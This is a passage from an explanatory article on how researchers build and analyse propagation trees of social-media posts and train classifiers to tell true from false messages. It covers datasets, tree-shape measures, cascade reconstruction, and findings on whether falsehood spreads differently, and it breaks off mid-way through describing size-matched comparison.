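# Tracing how misleading messages spread on social networks with machine-learning classifiers

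## What is a propagation tree, and what is a classifier asked to do with it?

When someone posts a message on a social network, other users can share it or reply to it, and further users can respond to those responses. The record of who responded to whom forms a propagation tree, with the original post as its root. Over the past decade or so, researchers have trained machine-learning classifiers (programs that learn from labelled examples how to sort new cases into classes) to judge from such trees whether the original message is true or false. They hope that people share and answer falsehoods differently from truths, and that the difference is detectable in the tree even when the message's wording offers few clues. Much of the data comes from Twitter, now called X, and from Sina Weibo, a similar Chinese platform.

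*Detect Rumors in Microblog Posts Using Propagation Structure via Kernel Learning* (Ma, Gao and Wong, 2017) opens with the case of Eric Tucker, who had about 40 Twitter followers. On 9 November 2016, Tucker posted the false claim that buses were bringing paid protesters to a demonstration against Donald Trump in Austin, Texas. Influential users and communities, including Trump, promoted it, and within a couple of days people had shared it more than 16,000 times on Twitter and 350,000 times on Facebook. In the propagation tree of this message, Tucker's tweet is the root, each retweet or reply adds a post, and a line (an edge) joins each post to the one it responds to. The tree covers only Twitter, so it excludes the Facebook shares.

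On Weibo, a single post can show part of such a path, because the text of a repost often includes the names of the users who passed the message along. In an example from *Tabular Foundation Models for Multi-View Information Cascade Popularity Prediction* (2026), user B reposts a message by user D, and the text of the repost names C and then A, so the message went from D to A to C to B. Platforms do not always preserve this much detail, and researchers then have to infer the missing links.

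### Cascades, conversations and networks

A propagation tree made only of shares is called a cascade, and one made only of replies and comments is called a conversation tree. *All-in-one* (Kochkina, Liakata and Zubiaga, 2018) includes a conversation about a rumour that the footballer Michael Essien had caught Ebola. It starts from one tweet and splits into three branches, and each reply can support the claim, deny it, question it or merely comment. A plain retweet adds no words, so it shows only that a user passed the message on. Some datasets mix shares and replies. Ma and colleagues, for example, count every retweet and reply as a post in the same tree.

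A diffusion network is a graph of the users who spread one story or link, and it may merge many cascades. In *Analysing How People Orient to and Spread Rumours in Social Media*, Zubiaga, Liakata and colleagues (2015) drew similar networks for eight news events, linking two users whenever one had retweeted the other's tweet about a rumour. Each network covers all the rumours about an event and doesn't show the order of the retweets. A graph like this has no single root, so "distance from the root" is undefined.

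The choice among these objects can determine the result of a comparison. If a post draws 100 retweets and 10 replies, its cascade has 101 posts, its conversation tree has 11, and the mixed tree has 111. If 50 people independently post the same link and each gets 10 retweets, there are 50 cascades of 11 posts each, or one diffusion network of up to 550 users. A study that compared the diffusion network of a false story with single cascades of true ones could find that the false story reached up to 50 times as many people only because it measured the two differently.

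Two papers can both report results on the standard Twitter15 dataset while using trees that differ about sevenfold in average size. In the 2017 paper, the average Twitter15 tree has 223 posts. Kochkina and Liakata (2020), in *Estimating predictive uncertainty for rumour verification models*, use a collection of the same name with 40,927 posts in 1,374 trees, or about 30 per tree. They treat the data as conversations, so the retweets have probably been removed.

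### Rumours and misinformation

Zubiaga and colleagues define a rumour as "a circulating story of questionable veracity", one that seems credible but is hard to check. Such a story may later turn out to be true, although in everyday English a rumour is often taken to be false. Of the 330 rumour conversations they examined closely, 159 concerned claims that proved true, 68 concerned false claims, and 103 concerned claims that remained unverified.

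In *A Survey of Fake News*, Zhou and Zafarani (2020) distinguish misinformation from related terms by truth and intent. Misinformation is false, whatever its purpose; disinformation is false and meant to mislead; a rumour can be true or false, with any intent. They also list cherry-picking, which misleads with statements that are usually true. A classifier that sorts messages into true and false has no class for cherry-picking, so the "misleading messages" in this field are mostly false ones.

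Researchers use the terms "rumour" and "rumour detection" inconsistently. Ma and colleagues equate rumours with fake information in their abstract, yet their data include a class of true rumours. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2019) point out in their survey, *Rumor Detection on Social Media*, that "rumor detection" is used for two separate tasks. Some researchers use it for separating rumours from ordinary posts, and call the next step, finding out whether a rumour is true, "rumour verification". Others, including Li, Zhang and colleagues, use "rumor detection" for that next step. A high score on one task is not evidence of skill at the other, because a program can become good at spotting contested claims without being able to tell which are correct.

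### Measuring the shape of a tree

Researchers mostly describe a tree's shape with a few numbers, including size, depth and maximum breadth. Size is the number of posts, including the root. Depth is the number of edges between the root and the post farthest from it. Maximum breadth is the largest number of posts at any one distance from the root.

The fourth number, structural virality, comes from Goel, Anderson and colleagues (2015), in *The Structural Virality of Online Diffusion*, who wanted to separate two ways of becoming popular. In a broadcast, a large audience takes the message directly from one source. In viral spread, each person passes it to only a few others, over many generations. Depth alone does not distinguish them well, because a huge broadcast with one long, thin branch is deep. The average distance from the root fails too: if a message travels down a long path and a celebrity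 at the end of it then broadcasts it, most posts lie far from the root although a single user caused nearly all of them. Goel and colleagues therefore took the average distance between all pairs of posts, a quantity that chemists had used since the 1940s to describe molecules. For a tree T with n posts,

ν(T) = (1 / (n(n − 1))) × Σᵢ Σⱼ dᵢⱼ

where dᵢⱼ is the number of steps on the shortest path between posts i and j. The double sum counts each pair twice, once in each direction, and so does n(n − 1), which makes the result a plain average over pairs.

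Two trees of five posts show the measures at work. Both have ten pairs.

- **Star.** Four users share the root directly. Depth is 1 and maximum breadth is 4. Four pairs join the root to a share, at distance 1, and the other six join two shares through the root, at distance 2. The distances add up to 4 + 12 = 16, so structural virality is 1.6.
- **Chain.** Each user shares the previous user's post. Depth is 4 and maximum breadth is 1. Four pairs lie at distance 1, three at distance 2, two at distance 3 and one at distance 4. The sum is 4 + 6 + 6 + 4 = 20, so structural virality is 2.0.

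At this size, a star and a chain have nearly the same virality. The gap widens as trees grow, because a star of n posts has virality 2 − 2/n, which never reaches 2, while a chain has (n + 1)/3. With 100 posts, the values are 1.98 and about 33.7. A chain of five posts has a virality of exactly 2 and a broadcast to a million people has one just below 2, so a reader who sees a value of 2.0 can't tell them apart without knowing the tree's size. Goel and colleagues also mention that two stars joined by one long path score high, although nobody would call them viral.

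Large trees of any shape are rare. Goel and colleagues cite earlier work finding that more than 99% of cascades are tiny and end within one generation. Getting trees with enough structure to study requires selecting for popularity, as the builders of the classification datasets did.

### A tree goes in, a label comes out

Ma and colleagues formally define a propagation tree as a pair of sets, T(r) = ⟨V, E⟩, where r is the root, V contains the posts and E contains the directed edges between them. Each post v comes with its text, the time elapsed since the root appeared, and attributes of the user who wrote it, such as follower count and verification status. Their classifier takes T(r) and labels r as a non-rumour, true rumour, false rumour or unverified rumour. Other studies use only true and false, or leave out the non-rumours. The numbers attached to each post are its node features, and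 a classifier may use all of them, some of them or only the edges.

Classifiers also differ in what they label. Much of the earlier work labeled events, each made up of many original posts about the same story and their retweets and replies. Ma and colleagues instead label a single original post. This matters because two posts about the same event can need opposite labels, as when one spreads a false story and another denies it.

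Researchers divide the labelled trees into a training set, from which the program learns, and a test set, which they hold back to measure how well it classifies trees it was not trained on. During training, the program adjusts its internal parameters to fit the known labels as closely as possible. Many studies also set aside a small development set for choosing among versions of the program. For example, *It's about Time* (Mu, Bontcheva and Aletras, 2023) uses 70% of the posts for training, 10% for development and 20% for testing. When there is little data, researchers often use cross-validation, rotating the test set so that every tree is in it once. They can draw the sets at random, train on earlier messages and test on later ones (a chronological split), or hold out all the trees of one news event at a time, as Kochkina and colleagues do.

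The simplest score is accuracy, the share of all messages that the classifier labels correctly. Accuracy can be misleadingly high when one class is much larger than the others. If 100 of 1,000 messages are false, a program that labels every message true has an accuracy of 90% but finds none of the false ones. Precision and recall measure performance on the target class only, here the false messages. Suppose another program flags 120 of the messages as false, 80 of them correctly. Its precision, the share of flags that are correct, is 80/120, or 67%. Its recall, the share of false messages that it finds, is 80/100, or 80%. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2pr/(p + r), and is low whenever either of them is low. This program has an F1 score of 73% and an accuracy of 94%, only four points higher than the accuracy of the program that labels every message true.

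With more than two classes, researchers compute F1 for each class and average the results with equal weight, which gives macro F1. Li and colleagues prefer macro F1 for skewed data, and the PHEME dataset of Twitter conversations shows why. It contains 2,402 rumours, of which 1,067 are true, 638 false and 697 unverified. A classifier that labels every rumour "true" has an accuracy of 44% but a macro F1 of about 21%, because F1 is zero for the two classes it never predicts.

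### The standard datasets and their labels

Most results in this field are based on a handful of datasets. The table takes its counts for the two Twitter sets from Ma and colleagues and its counts for PHEME from Kochkina and colleagues. It also uses counts from *A Gradient Tree Boosting based Approach to Rumor Detecting on Sina Weibo* (2018) and, for FakeNewsNet, from *FakeNewsNet* by Shu, Mahudeswaran and colleagues (2018).

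| Dataset | Size | Classes | Kind of tree | Origin of labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter15 | 1,490 trees, 223 posts on average | 374 non-rumour, 370 false, 372 true, 374 unverified | Retweets and replies mixed | Debunking websites, by way of the event |
| Twitter16 | 818 trees, 251 posts on average | 205 non-rumour, 205 false, 205 true, 203 unverified | Retweets and replies mixed | As for Twitter15 |
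| PHEME | 6,425 trees, 16 posts on average | 4,023 non-rumour, 638 false, 1,067 true, 697 unverified | Conversation trees | Journalists |
| Weibo | 4,664 events, 816 posts on average | 2,313 rumour (false), 2,351 non-rumour | Reposts and replies mixed | The platform's own debunking centre; accounts of the non-rumours differ |
| FakeNewsNet: PolitiFact | 1,056 articles | 432 fake, 624 real | Retweets and replies under an article | Fact-checkers |
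| FakeNewsNet: GossipCop | 22,140 articles | 5,323 fake, 16,817 real | Retweets and replies under an article | Fact-checkers for "fake", source label for "real" |

A veracity label should reflect a check of the message itself. For Twitter15 and Twitter16, Ma and colleagues took the verdict on each event from debunking websites such as Snopes and applied it to the popular tweets about that event. If a tweet denied a false story, they labeled the tweet true. The smallest tree in Twitter15 has 55 posts because they left out unpopular tweets, which they considered to have little impact.

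To build the PHEME dataset, Zubiaga and colleagues collected tweets during nine news events, among them the 2014 unrest in Ferguson and the 2015 attack on the newspaper Charlie Hebdo, and kept those with many retweets. Journalists who had followed the events marked which tweets were rumours, grouped them into stories and, once the facts had emerged, judged each story true, false or unverified. A script then gathered the replies. A non-journalist on Kochkina and colleagues' team repeated the veracity judgements for the five largest events, and the new labels overlapped with the journalists' by only 60–65%. Some of that gap comes from the difference in expertise, but some may arise because the judgements are difficult, in which case no classifier should be expected to match the labels perfectly.

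The Weibo collection comes from *Detecting rumors from microblogs with recurrent neural networks* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2016). Its rumours are false messages exposed by Sina's community management centre, where the company publishes known misinformation. The origin of the non-rumours is less clear. Mu and colleagues describe them as posts from Chinese media. *CED* (2018), which reports a larger Weibo collection built with the same method, took its non-rumours from ordinary threads that nobody had reported as rumours. Under that method, "true" means only that no complaint had succeeded, which is a weaker standard than checking the message.

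Source labels are even weaker, because they depend on where a message links rather than what it claims. Shu and colleagues describe an older collection, BS Detector, whose labels come entirely from a list of unreliable web domains. Their own GossipCop data combine story ratings with source labels. GossipCop was a website that rated entertainment stories from 0 (fake) to 10 (real). Almost 90% of its stories scored below 5, and Shu and colleagues labeled these fake. To get enough real stories, they took articles from the entertainment site E! Online and labeled them all real.

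This choice affects the data. By their figures, about 11% of the tweets that posted GossipCop's fake stories were retweeted, against 3% of those that posted the real ones. In the PolitiFact part, where fact-checkers judged both classes, tweets of real stories were retweeted more often than tweets of fake ones (17% against 14%). Politics and celebrity gossip may spread differently, but the accounts that posted the real GossipCop stories sent about eleven such tweets each, compared with two for the fake stories. This suggests that the data reflect the habits of people or programs that circulate E! Online links. A classifier could score well by recognising those habits, without learning anything about falsehood.

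The FakeNewsNet graphs also differ from the rest because their root is a news article. The tweets came from a search for the article's headline, so a single graph can contain many independent posts and their responses, which makes it closer to a small diffusion network than to a cascade. *The Impact of Data Characteristics on GNN Evaluation for Detecting Fake News* (Karn and Jensen, 2025) uses versions with 5,464 graphs for GossipCop and 314 for PolitiFact, with fake and real in roughly equal numbers. Most posts in these graphs are one step from the root.

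Copies of the Twitter datasets lose posts over time. Publishers usually release only post identifiers and labels, so each new team has to download the posts again, and by then users have deleted some of them or closed their accounts. *Call Attention to Rumors* (2017) reports a loss of about 10% from a related Twitter collection, and *Rumour Detection via News Propagation Dynamics and User Representation Learning* (2019) a loss of about 13.8%, although its Weibo posts were still complete. Kochkina and Liakata used copies with 1,374 trees for Twitter15 and 735 for Twitter16, down from 1,490 and 818.

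Trees for false rumours are more likely to be missing than trees for non-rumours. Between the original Twitter16 and the later copy, the number of false rumours fell from 205 to 173, a loss of 16%, while the number of non-rumours fell from 205 to 199, a loss of 3%. In Twitter15, the losses were 9% and 3%. The cause is probably deletion. If so, the remaining false messages are those their authors left up, and they may spread differently from the ones that disappeared.

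PHEME also comes in several sizes. Journalists originally annotated 7,507 threads, the 2018 release has 6,425, and many papers use 5,802. Mu and colleagues say the 5,802 threads cover all nine events, but that number equals the total for the five largest events in the 2018 release.

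## How is a spreading path reconstructed when the platform hides part of it?

To draw a propagation tree, a researcher has to know which post each user was responding to. Twitter's data usually do not contain this information for retweets. The record of a retweet includes the user who made it, the time and a copy of the original post. According to X's *Enterprise data dictionary*, when someone retweets a retweet, the record still includes the original post but omits the retweet in between. If Ben retweets Ana's post and Cara then retweets Ben's retweet, the record of Cara's retweet includes Ana's name but not Ben's.

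A tree built directly from these records is always a star, with the original post at the centre and every retweet one step away. Pierri, Piccardi and Ceri (2020), in *Topology comparison of Twitter diffusion networks effectively reveals misleading information*, call this an unavoidable limitation of working with public Twitter data. The tree's size is still correct, apart from deleted posts. Its depth, maximum breadth and structural virality add no further information, because the depth is always 1 and the other two follow from the size. A classifier trained on such stars can learn from the number of retweets, their timing and the users involved, but not from who passed the message to whom.

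Each reply names the post it answers, so replies do not have this problem. Quote tweets, in which users add their own words to a post they share, contain the quoted post even if that post is itself a quote. A tree that mixes retweets and replies can therefore show how the replies really branched while misleadingly linking every retweet directly to the original post, in a star shape.

### Time-inferred diffusion

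The usual remedy is time-inferred diffusion, which builds on the work of Goel and colleagues. It rests on the assumption that people share what they have seen from accounts they follow. For each share, the researcher needs to know who made it, when, and which accounts that user followed. The procedure has four steps:

1. Put all the shares in order of time.
2. For each user, list the accounts they follow that had already shared the message. These are the possible parents.
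3. If there is one possible parent, draw an edge to it. If there are several, choose one by a fixed rule.
4. If there is none, treat the user as the root of a new tree.

Goel and colleagues traced web links, which many people can post independently, so a new root often makes sense in their data. When a user has several possible parents, their rule for choosing one depends on how the user shared the link. If the user credited no one, the parent is the followed account that shared the link most recently. If the user credited someone by typing "RT" and a name, the parent is the followed account that most recently brought that person's post to the user. If the user made an official retweet with Twitter's own button, the parent is the account that put the tweet in the user's timeline, because a tweet appeared there only once, however many followed accounts had retweeted it.

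Vosoughi, Roy and Aral (2018), in *The spread of true and false news online*, reconstructed paths by directly linking any retweeter who follows the original author to the original post, even if that retweeter also follows someone else who retweeted it.

These rules can produce quite different trees from the same data. Suppose that five users share a message:

| User | Time | Earlier sharers whom the user follows |
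|---|---|---|
| Ana | 12:00 | None (original post) |
| Ben | 12:05 | Ana |
| Cara | 12:10 | Ben |
| Dev | 12:20 | Ana and Cara |
| Eli | 12:30 | Dev |

Only Dev has two possible parents. If the most recent sharer is the parent, Dev belongs under Cara, and the tree is a single chain from Ana through Ben, Cara and Dev to Eli, with a depth of 4 and a maximum breadth of 1. If followers of the original author belong under the original post, Dev belongs under Ana, and the tree has two branches, Ana–Ben–Cara and Ana–Dev–Eli, with a depth and maximum breadth of 2. Structural virality is 2.0 either way, because both trees are chains of five posts, with the root at the end of one and in the middle of the other. The raw Twitter data would give a star with a depth of 1 and a structural virality of 1.6.

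Goel and colleagues estimate that their procedure finds the right parent about 95% of the time. Official retweets and credited reposts made up 75% of their data, and they consider the parents in those cases almost certainly correct. For the other 25%, they used the most-recent rule, which picked the right parent 79% of the time when they tested it on the official retweets. They combined these figures to get the 95% estimate.

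That is a high rate for a single edge, but errors compound along a path. If they are independent, a chain of ten edges is entirely correct about 60% of the time at 95% accuracy, and about 9% of the time at 79%. The "right" parents in the test also came from follower lists and timeline rules, not from records of what people had read. The data are from 2011 and 2012, and feeds have changed since. DeVerna, Pierri and colleagues (2024), in *How the cascade inference problem distorts information diffusion*, note that at least half of X's "For You" feed now consists of posts from accounts the user does not follow. Someone who finds a message through one of those posts will have no possible parent in the follower data, or will have the wrong one.

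Researchers also need to know whom a user followed at the time of a retweet, but Twitter supplied only current lists. Vosoughi and colleagues estimated past lists from the dates when an account's followers joined Twitter and the order in which Twitter listed them, newest follower first. If Ben followed Ana after Cara did, he must have done so after Cara joined Twitter. Cara's joining date is therefore the earliest Ben could have followed Ana, but he may have done so much later.

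Follower lists are slow and expensive to collect, so some researchers use other signs of contact. Pena, MacCarron and O'Sullivan (2025), in *Finding polarized communities and tracking information diffusion on Twitter*, studied tweets about Ireland's 2018 abortion referendum and looked for each user's parent in the network of who had mentioned whom. An appendix to the 2023 version of their paper compares this method with using follower lists. The same 15,340 retweeted posts produced 57,430 cascades with follower lists and 24,983 with mentions. Each post should have exactly one cascade, so the extra cascades begin with users for whom the method found no parent. Pena and colleagues conclude that mentions worked better. However, fewer cascades do not prove that the edges are right, because a rule that put every user directly under the original post would produce exactly one cascade per post.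 Their main finding, that the division between the two camps affected how information spread, was the same with both methods.

### Inferring links from timing

Without follower lists, researchers can still estimate who is likely to have influenced whom. *#DebateNight* (2018), a study of automated accounts during the first US presidential debate of 2016, starts from every tree that is compatible with the order of the retweets. The second post has one possible parent, the third has two, and so on, which gives (n − 1)! trees for n posts, or 24 for five posts and about 120 quadrillion for 20. The method estimates each user's contribution across all the trees instead of choosing one, and it gives more weight to edges between posts close together in time and to parents with more influence. *Leveraging Motifs to Model the Temporal Dynamics of Diffusion Networks* (2019) provides some evidence for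 the emphasis on time, reporting that most users reshare a message from someone who had shared it shortly before.

Another approach pools many messages. If Ben often posts a story shortly after Ana does, and rarely posts stories that Ana ignores, there is probably a path from Ana to Ben, even if neither follows the other. *Network Inference from a Mixture of Diffusion Models for Fake News Mitigation* (Sharma, He and colleagues, 2020) builds on a standard model called the independent cascade. In this model, each user who shares a story has one chance to pass it on to each contact who has not yet shared it, with a probability of success specific to that pair. If Ana passes stories to Dev with probability 0.2, Cara does so with probability 0.5, and both have just shared the same story, the chance that Dev shares it next is 1 − (0.8 × 0.5) = 0.6.

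Sharma and colleagues suspected that people treat true and false stories differently, so they gave each pair of users two probabilities, one for each kind of story. For example, Ana might often pass true stories to Dev but rarely pass him false ones. The data do not include truth labels, so the program has to estimate both sets of probabilities and work out which set applies to each story. It does this with a general method called expectation-maximisation. The program uses the current probabilities to calculate how likely each story is to belong to either group, then uses those results to re-estimate the probabilities, and repeats the cycle until the values settle. Identifying which of the two groups is the false one requires some outside information.

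The method needs users who appear repeatedly. Sharma and colleagues worked with two Twitter collections, one with 111 stories and 117,824 users and the other with 992 stories and 233,719 users. For the inference, they kept only users with at least five posts in a collection, which left about 3,000 and 7,000 users and excluded about 97%. The method also estimates probabilities for pairs of users rather than the path of any particular message. These probabilities can suggest which users tend to spread stories to others, but an analyst who wants the depth of one tree still has to choose a parent for each post.

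How well such methods recover hidden links depends heavily on the data. *Limits of Multilayer Diffusion Network Inference in Social Media Research* (2021) identifies conditions under which accuracy is extremely low and recommends checking whether inference is suitable before running it on real data.

### How far the assumptions change the findings

DeVerna and colleagues set out to measure how much these choices matter. They built a method with adjustable assumptions, called Probabilistic Diffusion Inference, and reconstructed the same cascades many times. Unlike time-inferred diffusion, it does not use follower lists to rule anyone out, and every earlier sharer is a possible parent. The probability that user j is the parent of user i is

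pᵢⱼ = γ × pᵢⱼ(followers) + (1 − γ) × pᵢⱼ(recency)

The followers term is j's number of followers divided by the total number for all possible parents. The recency term is Δ^(−α) divided by its sum over all possible parents, where Δ is the time between the two shares. A higher γ gives more weight to accounts with many followers, and a higher α gives more weight to the latest sharers.

In the earlier example, suppose Ana has 9,000 followers and Ben and Cara have 500 each. When Dev shares the message, Ana's post is 20 minutes old, Ben's is 15 and Cara's is 10. With α = 2 and γ = 0.25, Cara is the most likely parent at 46%, followed by Ana at 34%. With γ = 0.75, Ana is the most likely parent at 71%, and Cara is at 19%. The correct value of γ can't be determined from the data.

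DeVerna and colleagues combined three values of γ (0.25, 0.5 and 0.75) with three values of α (1.1, 2 and 3), and drew 100 random versions for each of the nine settings. They first compared the results with the raw stars, using 10,000 Twitter cascades from the week before the 2022 US midterm elections and 4,710 cascades from March 2024 on Bluesky, a similar platform. They ranked users by reshares received, before and after reconstruction. The correlation between the two rankings, where 1 means that the order is unchanged, was between 0.19 and 0.33 on Twitter and between 0.45 and 0.61 on Bluesky. In a comparison at one setting, only about a tenth of the Twitter users who were in the top 5% before or after reconstruction were in it both times. Some change was inevitable, because a star gives all the credit to the original poster, but these figures indicate that a list of "superspreaders" drawn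 from raw retweets may be largely a list of people who write popular posts.

Reconstruction also changed how users were grouped. DeVerna and colleagues used a standard program that sorts users into communities by who reshares whom. Because the program involves some chance, the communities from repeated runs on the same raw Twitter data typically overlapped by about 80%. Communities in the raw and reconstructed data overlapped by about 25%. On Bluesky, the figures were 60% and 30%.

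The results most relevant to classifiers concern the shapes of individual trees. DeVerna and colleagues used their own method to reconstruct more than 40,000 cascades that Vosoughi and colleagues had built with time-inferred diffusion. For cascades of more than about 100 posts, the two versions shared less than 20% of their combined edges. Random versions generated with a single setting also differed widely, so part of this disagreement comes from choosing parents at random.

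Depth, maximum breadth and structural virality also changed. With more weight on recency, trees became deeper and narrower. Of 135 comparisons between methods or settings, 122 showed a statistically significant difference, but with so many cascades even a gap of two percentage points can be significant, so the sizes of the gaps are more informative. When DeVerna and colleagues compared time-inferred diffusion with their own method, the largest gap between the cumulative distributions of depth was 31 to 37 percentage points, while the gap between any two settings of their method was at most 15 points. For structural virality, the gaps were 16 to 20 points between methods and at most 10 between settings. The choice of method thus mattered more than the settings. Some of the gap in depth may come from averaging, because their method gave each cascade's depth as a mean over 100 reconstructed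 versions, which can be a fraction, while time-inferred diffusion always gives a whole number.

DeVerna and colleagues acknowledge that none of this shows the new method is more accurate than the old one, since there is no public record of the true paths to test either method against.

### What other platforms record

Platforms differ in how much of the path they preserve, and some preserve it for one kind of response but not another.

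| Platform and action | What the record names | Intermediate sharer included? |
|---|---|---|
| X, retweet | The original post | No |
| X, quote | The quoted post | Yes, if the user quoted a quote |
| X, reply | The post it answers | Yes |
| Reddit, comment | The post or comment it answers | Yes |
| Weibo, repost | The original post and often, in the text, the users in between | Often |
| Telegram, forward | The original sender or channel, unless hidden | No |
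| Bluesky, repost | The original post | Not in older records |
| Facebook, share | Only totals, for most outside researchers | No |

Reddit's comment trees need no reconstruction, but they show who replied to whom, not how readers found the discussion. Telegram forwards hide intermediate steps, much as retweets do. If a message is forwarded from channel A to channel B and then from B to C, the copy in C normally credits A, not B.

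Bluesky appears to be changing what it records about reposts. In the version of the repost format given in pub.dev's *appBskyFeedRepost top-level constant*, a repost contains only a reference to the original post and a time. More recent server code by outside developers, hosted on Tangled, also stores a "via" value with each repost, which suggests that newer records can name the repost through which a user found the post. If so, researchers could test their reconstruction rules on Bluesky data, at least for reposts that include this value.

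Facebook has had much better data internally. DeVerna and colleagues describe two ways researchers with access have used it. Some linked each user to the person whose reshare they had clicked on before sharing the post. Others, working with Facebook's owner Meta, reconstructed about a billion trees by checking whose share button each user had pressed. The two methods can give different results. If Cara clicks on Ben's reshare, goes to Ana's original post and shares it from Ana's page, her parent in the tree is Ben by the first method and Ana by the second.

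### What an analyst can claim

Complete retweet data shows who posted a message first, who retweeted it, when, and how many people did so. An analyst still has to infer who got the message from whom. If Cara and Dev both retweeted it, the data can't establish that Dev got it from Cara. Even a record of where Dev clicked "retweet" wouldn't establish this, because he may have seen the message several times before. Goel and colleagues mention two other sources of error in tracing shared links. People who follow each other often have similar interests and may post the same link independently, or one may have sent it to the other by email or on another platform.

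Findings about large numbers of cascades can hold despite such errors, but this needs testing. Goel and colleagues repeated their analysis on 58,000 large cascades of long hashtags (topic labels of five or more words, seldom used outside Twitter) and found similar patterns of size and shape. Analysts can also rebuild their trees under several rules and report the range. For the five users above, they would report the depth as "2 or 4, depending on Dev's parent".

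A comparison of true and false messages should use the same rule to reconstruct both sets of trees, and a classifier needs the same rule in training and in use. Otherwise, the classifier may learn to recognise the reconstruction method. A shared rule can still leave some bias because its errors may be more common in one class, for example if false messages reach people through recommendations, rather than through accounts they follow, more often than true messages do. DeVerna and colleagues pooled true and false stories when they compared tree shapes, so their results do not show whether a difference between true and false stories would persist under other assumptions.

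## Do false messages spread along differently shaped paths from true ones?

The best-known evidence that false messages spread along differently shaped paths comes from Vosoughi and colleagues, who compared true and false rumours on Twitter from its first years to the end of 2016. They concluded that falsehood spread "farther, faster, deeper, and more broadly than the truth". Three years later, Jonas Juul and Johan Ugander reanalysed the same cascades and found that the differences in shape almost disappeared when they compared cascades of equal size. Studies of Weibo suggest a difference in shape that size does not explain, although some of it may come from how researchers chose the true messages.

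### How Vosoughi and colleagues collected their cascades

Vosoughi and colleagues' data contain about 126,000 cascades, each started by a different tweet, though their abstract calls them stories. The cascades belong to 2,448 rumours, so a typical rumour has many cascades. Of these rumours, 1,699 were false, 490 true and 259 mixed.

The labels come from six fact-checking websites, including Snopes and PolitiFact. Vosoughi and colleagues converted every verdict to a five-point scale and counted the two lowest grades as false, the two highest as true and the middle one as mixed. When two sites checked the same rumour, they agreed in 95–98% of cases.

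To find the rumours, the team searched Twitter's complete archive for replies that linked to one of the six sites. If someone answers a tweet with a link to a Snopes article, the tweet probably contains the claim the article is about. A program scored how similar the tweet's wording was to the article's headline. The team discarded pairs that scored below 0.5, inspected those between 0.5 and 0.9 by hand, and accepted the rest. They then looked for other original tweets with the same text, image or link, and gathered all the retweets. They left replies and quotes out of the cascades because someone who replies may be disagreeing.

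Their supplementary tables give the following figures for true and false cascades. The percentages are calculated from the counts.

| | False | True |
|---|---|---|
| Cascades | 82,605 | 24,409 |
| Cascades with at least one retweet | 31,858 (39%) | 6,149 (25%) |
| Largest size, in users | 46,895 | 1,649 |
| Greatest depth | 24 | 12 |
| Greatest maximum breadth | 29,527 | 1,559 |
| Highest structural virality | 10.25 | 5.72 |

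The main text gives the greatest depth of a true cascade as 10, not 12. It also reports that true rumours rarely reached more than 1,000 people, while the top 1% of false cascades routinely did. True rumours took about six times as long as false ones to reach 1,500 people, and about 20 times as long to reach a depth of 10.

The maximum values exaggerate the contrast somewhat, because there are more than three times as many false cascades as true ones, and a larger sample is more likely to include an extreme case. Vosoughi and colleagues therefore also compared the whole distributions using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, which is the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. It was 0.134 for both size and depth, on a scale from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that do not overlap.

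That number is the 13.4-percentage-point difference between the share of false cascades that had at least one retweet (about 38.6%) and the share of true ones that did (25.2%). The largest gap between the two groups, in both size and depth, is therefore in whether anyone retweeted the message at all. The huge cascades that made the study famous contribute little to this statistic.

A rumour's topic affected its chance of being retweeted more than its truth did. Among false rumours, 63% of political cascades had at least one retweet, compared with 26% of the others. Among true rumours, the figures were 37% and 18%. A true political rumour was therefore more likely to be retweeted than a false rumour about something else. False rumours were still more likely to be retweeted than true ones within each group, so differences in topic between true and false rumours do not explain the overall result.

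### Bots and the choice of rumours

Vosoughi and colleagues concluded that people, rather than automated accounts (bots), were mainly responsible for false rumours spreading further than true ones. They ran a detection program that scores each account from 0 (human) to 1 (bot) and removed accounts scoring 0.5 or more, which were 13.2% of the total. When they put the bots back and repeated the analysis, both kinds of rumour spread further, by similar proportions, and false ones still spread further than true ones. The difference also remained when they removed every cascade that a bot had started.

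But the size of the lead depended on the threshold for removing bots. The gap in the share of cascades that had any retweets was 16 percentage points with the bots included, 13 with the standard threshold of 0.5, and 5.5 with a threshold of 0.4, which removed 27% of accounts. This suggests that a fairly small group of unusual accounts contributed a lot to the gap. It does not show that bots caused it, because many of the extra accounts removed at 0.4 were probably people who tweet in a bot-like way.

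A second concern is that fact-checkers tend to check claims that are already circulating and disputed, rather than ordinary news reports. The "true" group in this study therefore consists of contested claims that turned out to be right, and the results may not apply to true news in general.

Vosoughi and colleagues tested part of this problem with a second sample. A program searched about three million tweets from 2016 for rumours, and three students investigated those that none of the six websites had covered. The resulting sample contained 169 rumours with 13,240 cascades. False cascades were again larger, deeper, broader and more viral than true ones. This sample does not depend on which rumours the fact-checkers chose but, as the team acknowledge, it may still favour rumours that spread widely, because a program has to detect a rumour before anyone can investigate it.

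Checking a message can also change how it spreads. *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online* estimates that posts on X to which users had attached corrections received considerably less engagement than they would have without them. If links to fact-checks similarly held back false rumours in the older Twitter data, the real lead of false rumours over true ones would be larger than the measured one.

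Vosoughi and colleagues mention an earlier study by Friggeri and colleagues of about 4,000 rumours on Facebook, in which true and false rumours had similar depths and true ones had more shares per rumour. They consider it less conclusive because its sample was smaller and predates the growth of false news after 2013. But the platforms also differ, and the lead that false rumours had on Twitter may not hold elsewhere.

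### Comparing cascades of equal size

Depth, breadth and structural virality all tend to rise with size, partly for arithmetic reasons. A cascade with depth d and maximum breadth b has d levels below the root, each with at most b posts, so its size n cannot exceed 1 + d × b. A cascade of 1,001 posts with a depth of 4 must therefore have at least 250 posts on one level. A cascade of the same size with no more than 20 posts on any level must have a depth of at least 50. As Ugander told Stanford Engineering, in *How do you beat fake news*, a story that reaches many people has to spread broadly, deeply or both.

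This can make two groups look different when they follow the same pattern. Suppose that every cascade of 2 posts has a depth of 1, every cascade of 10 posts a depth of 2, and every cascade of 500 posts a depth of 5, whether the message is true or false. Now suppose that the sizes are distributed as follows:

| Size | Depth | True cascades | False cascades |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 90 | 70 |
| 10 | 2 | 9 | 20 |
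| 500 | 5 | 1 | 10 |

False cascades have an average depth of 1.60, compared with 1.13 for true ones. False messages therefore appear to spread about 40% deeper, but true and false cascades of the same size do not differ in depth.

To separate shape from size, Juul and Ugander (2021), in *Comparing information diffusion mechanisms by matching on cascade size*, paired cascades of the same size. Seminar notes on the paper by Orozco Camacho describe the procedure:

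1. Take a true cascade and count its posts.
2. Find the false cascades with the same number of posts, and pick one at random.
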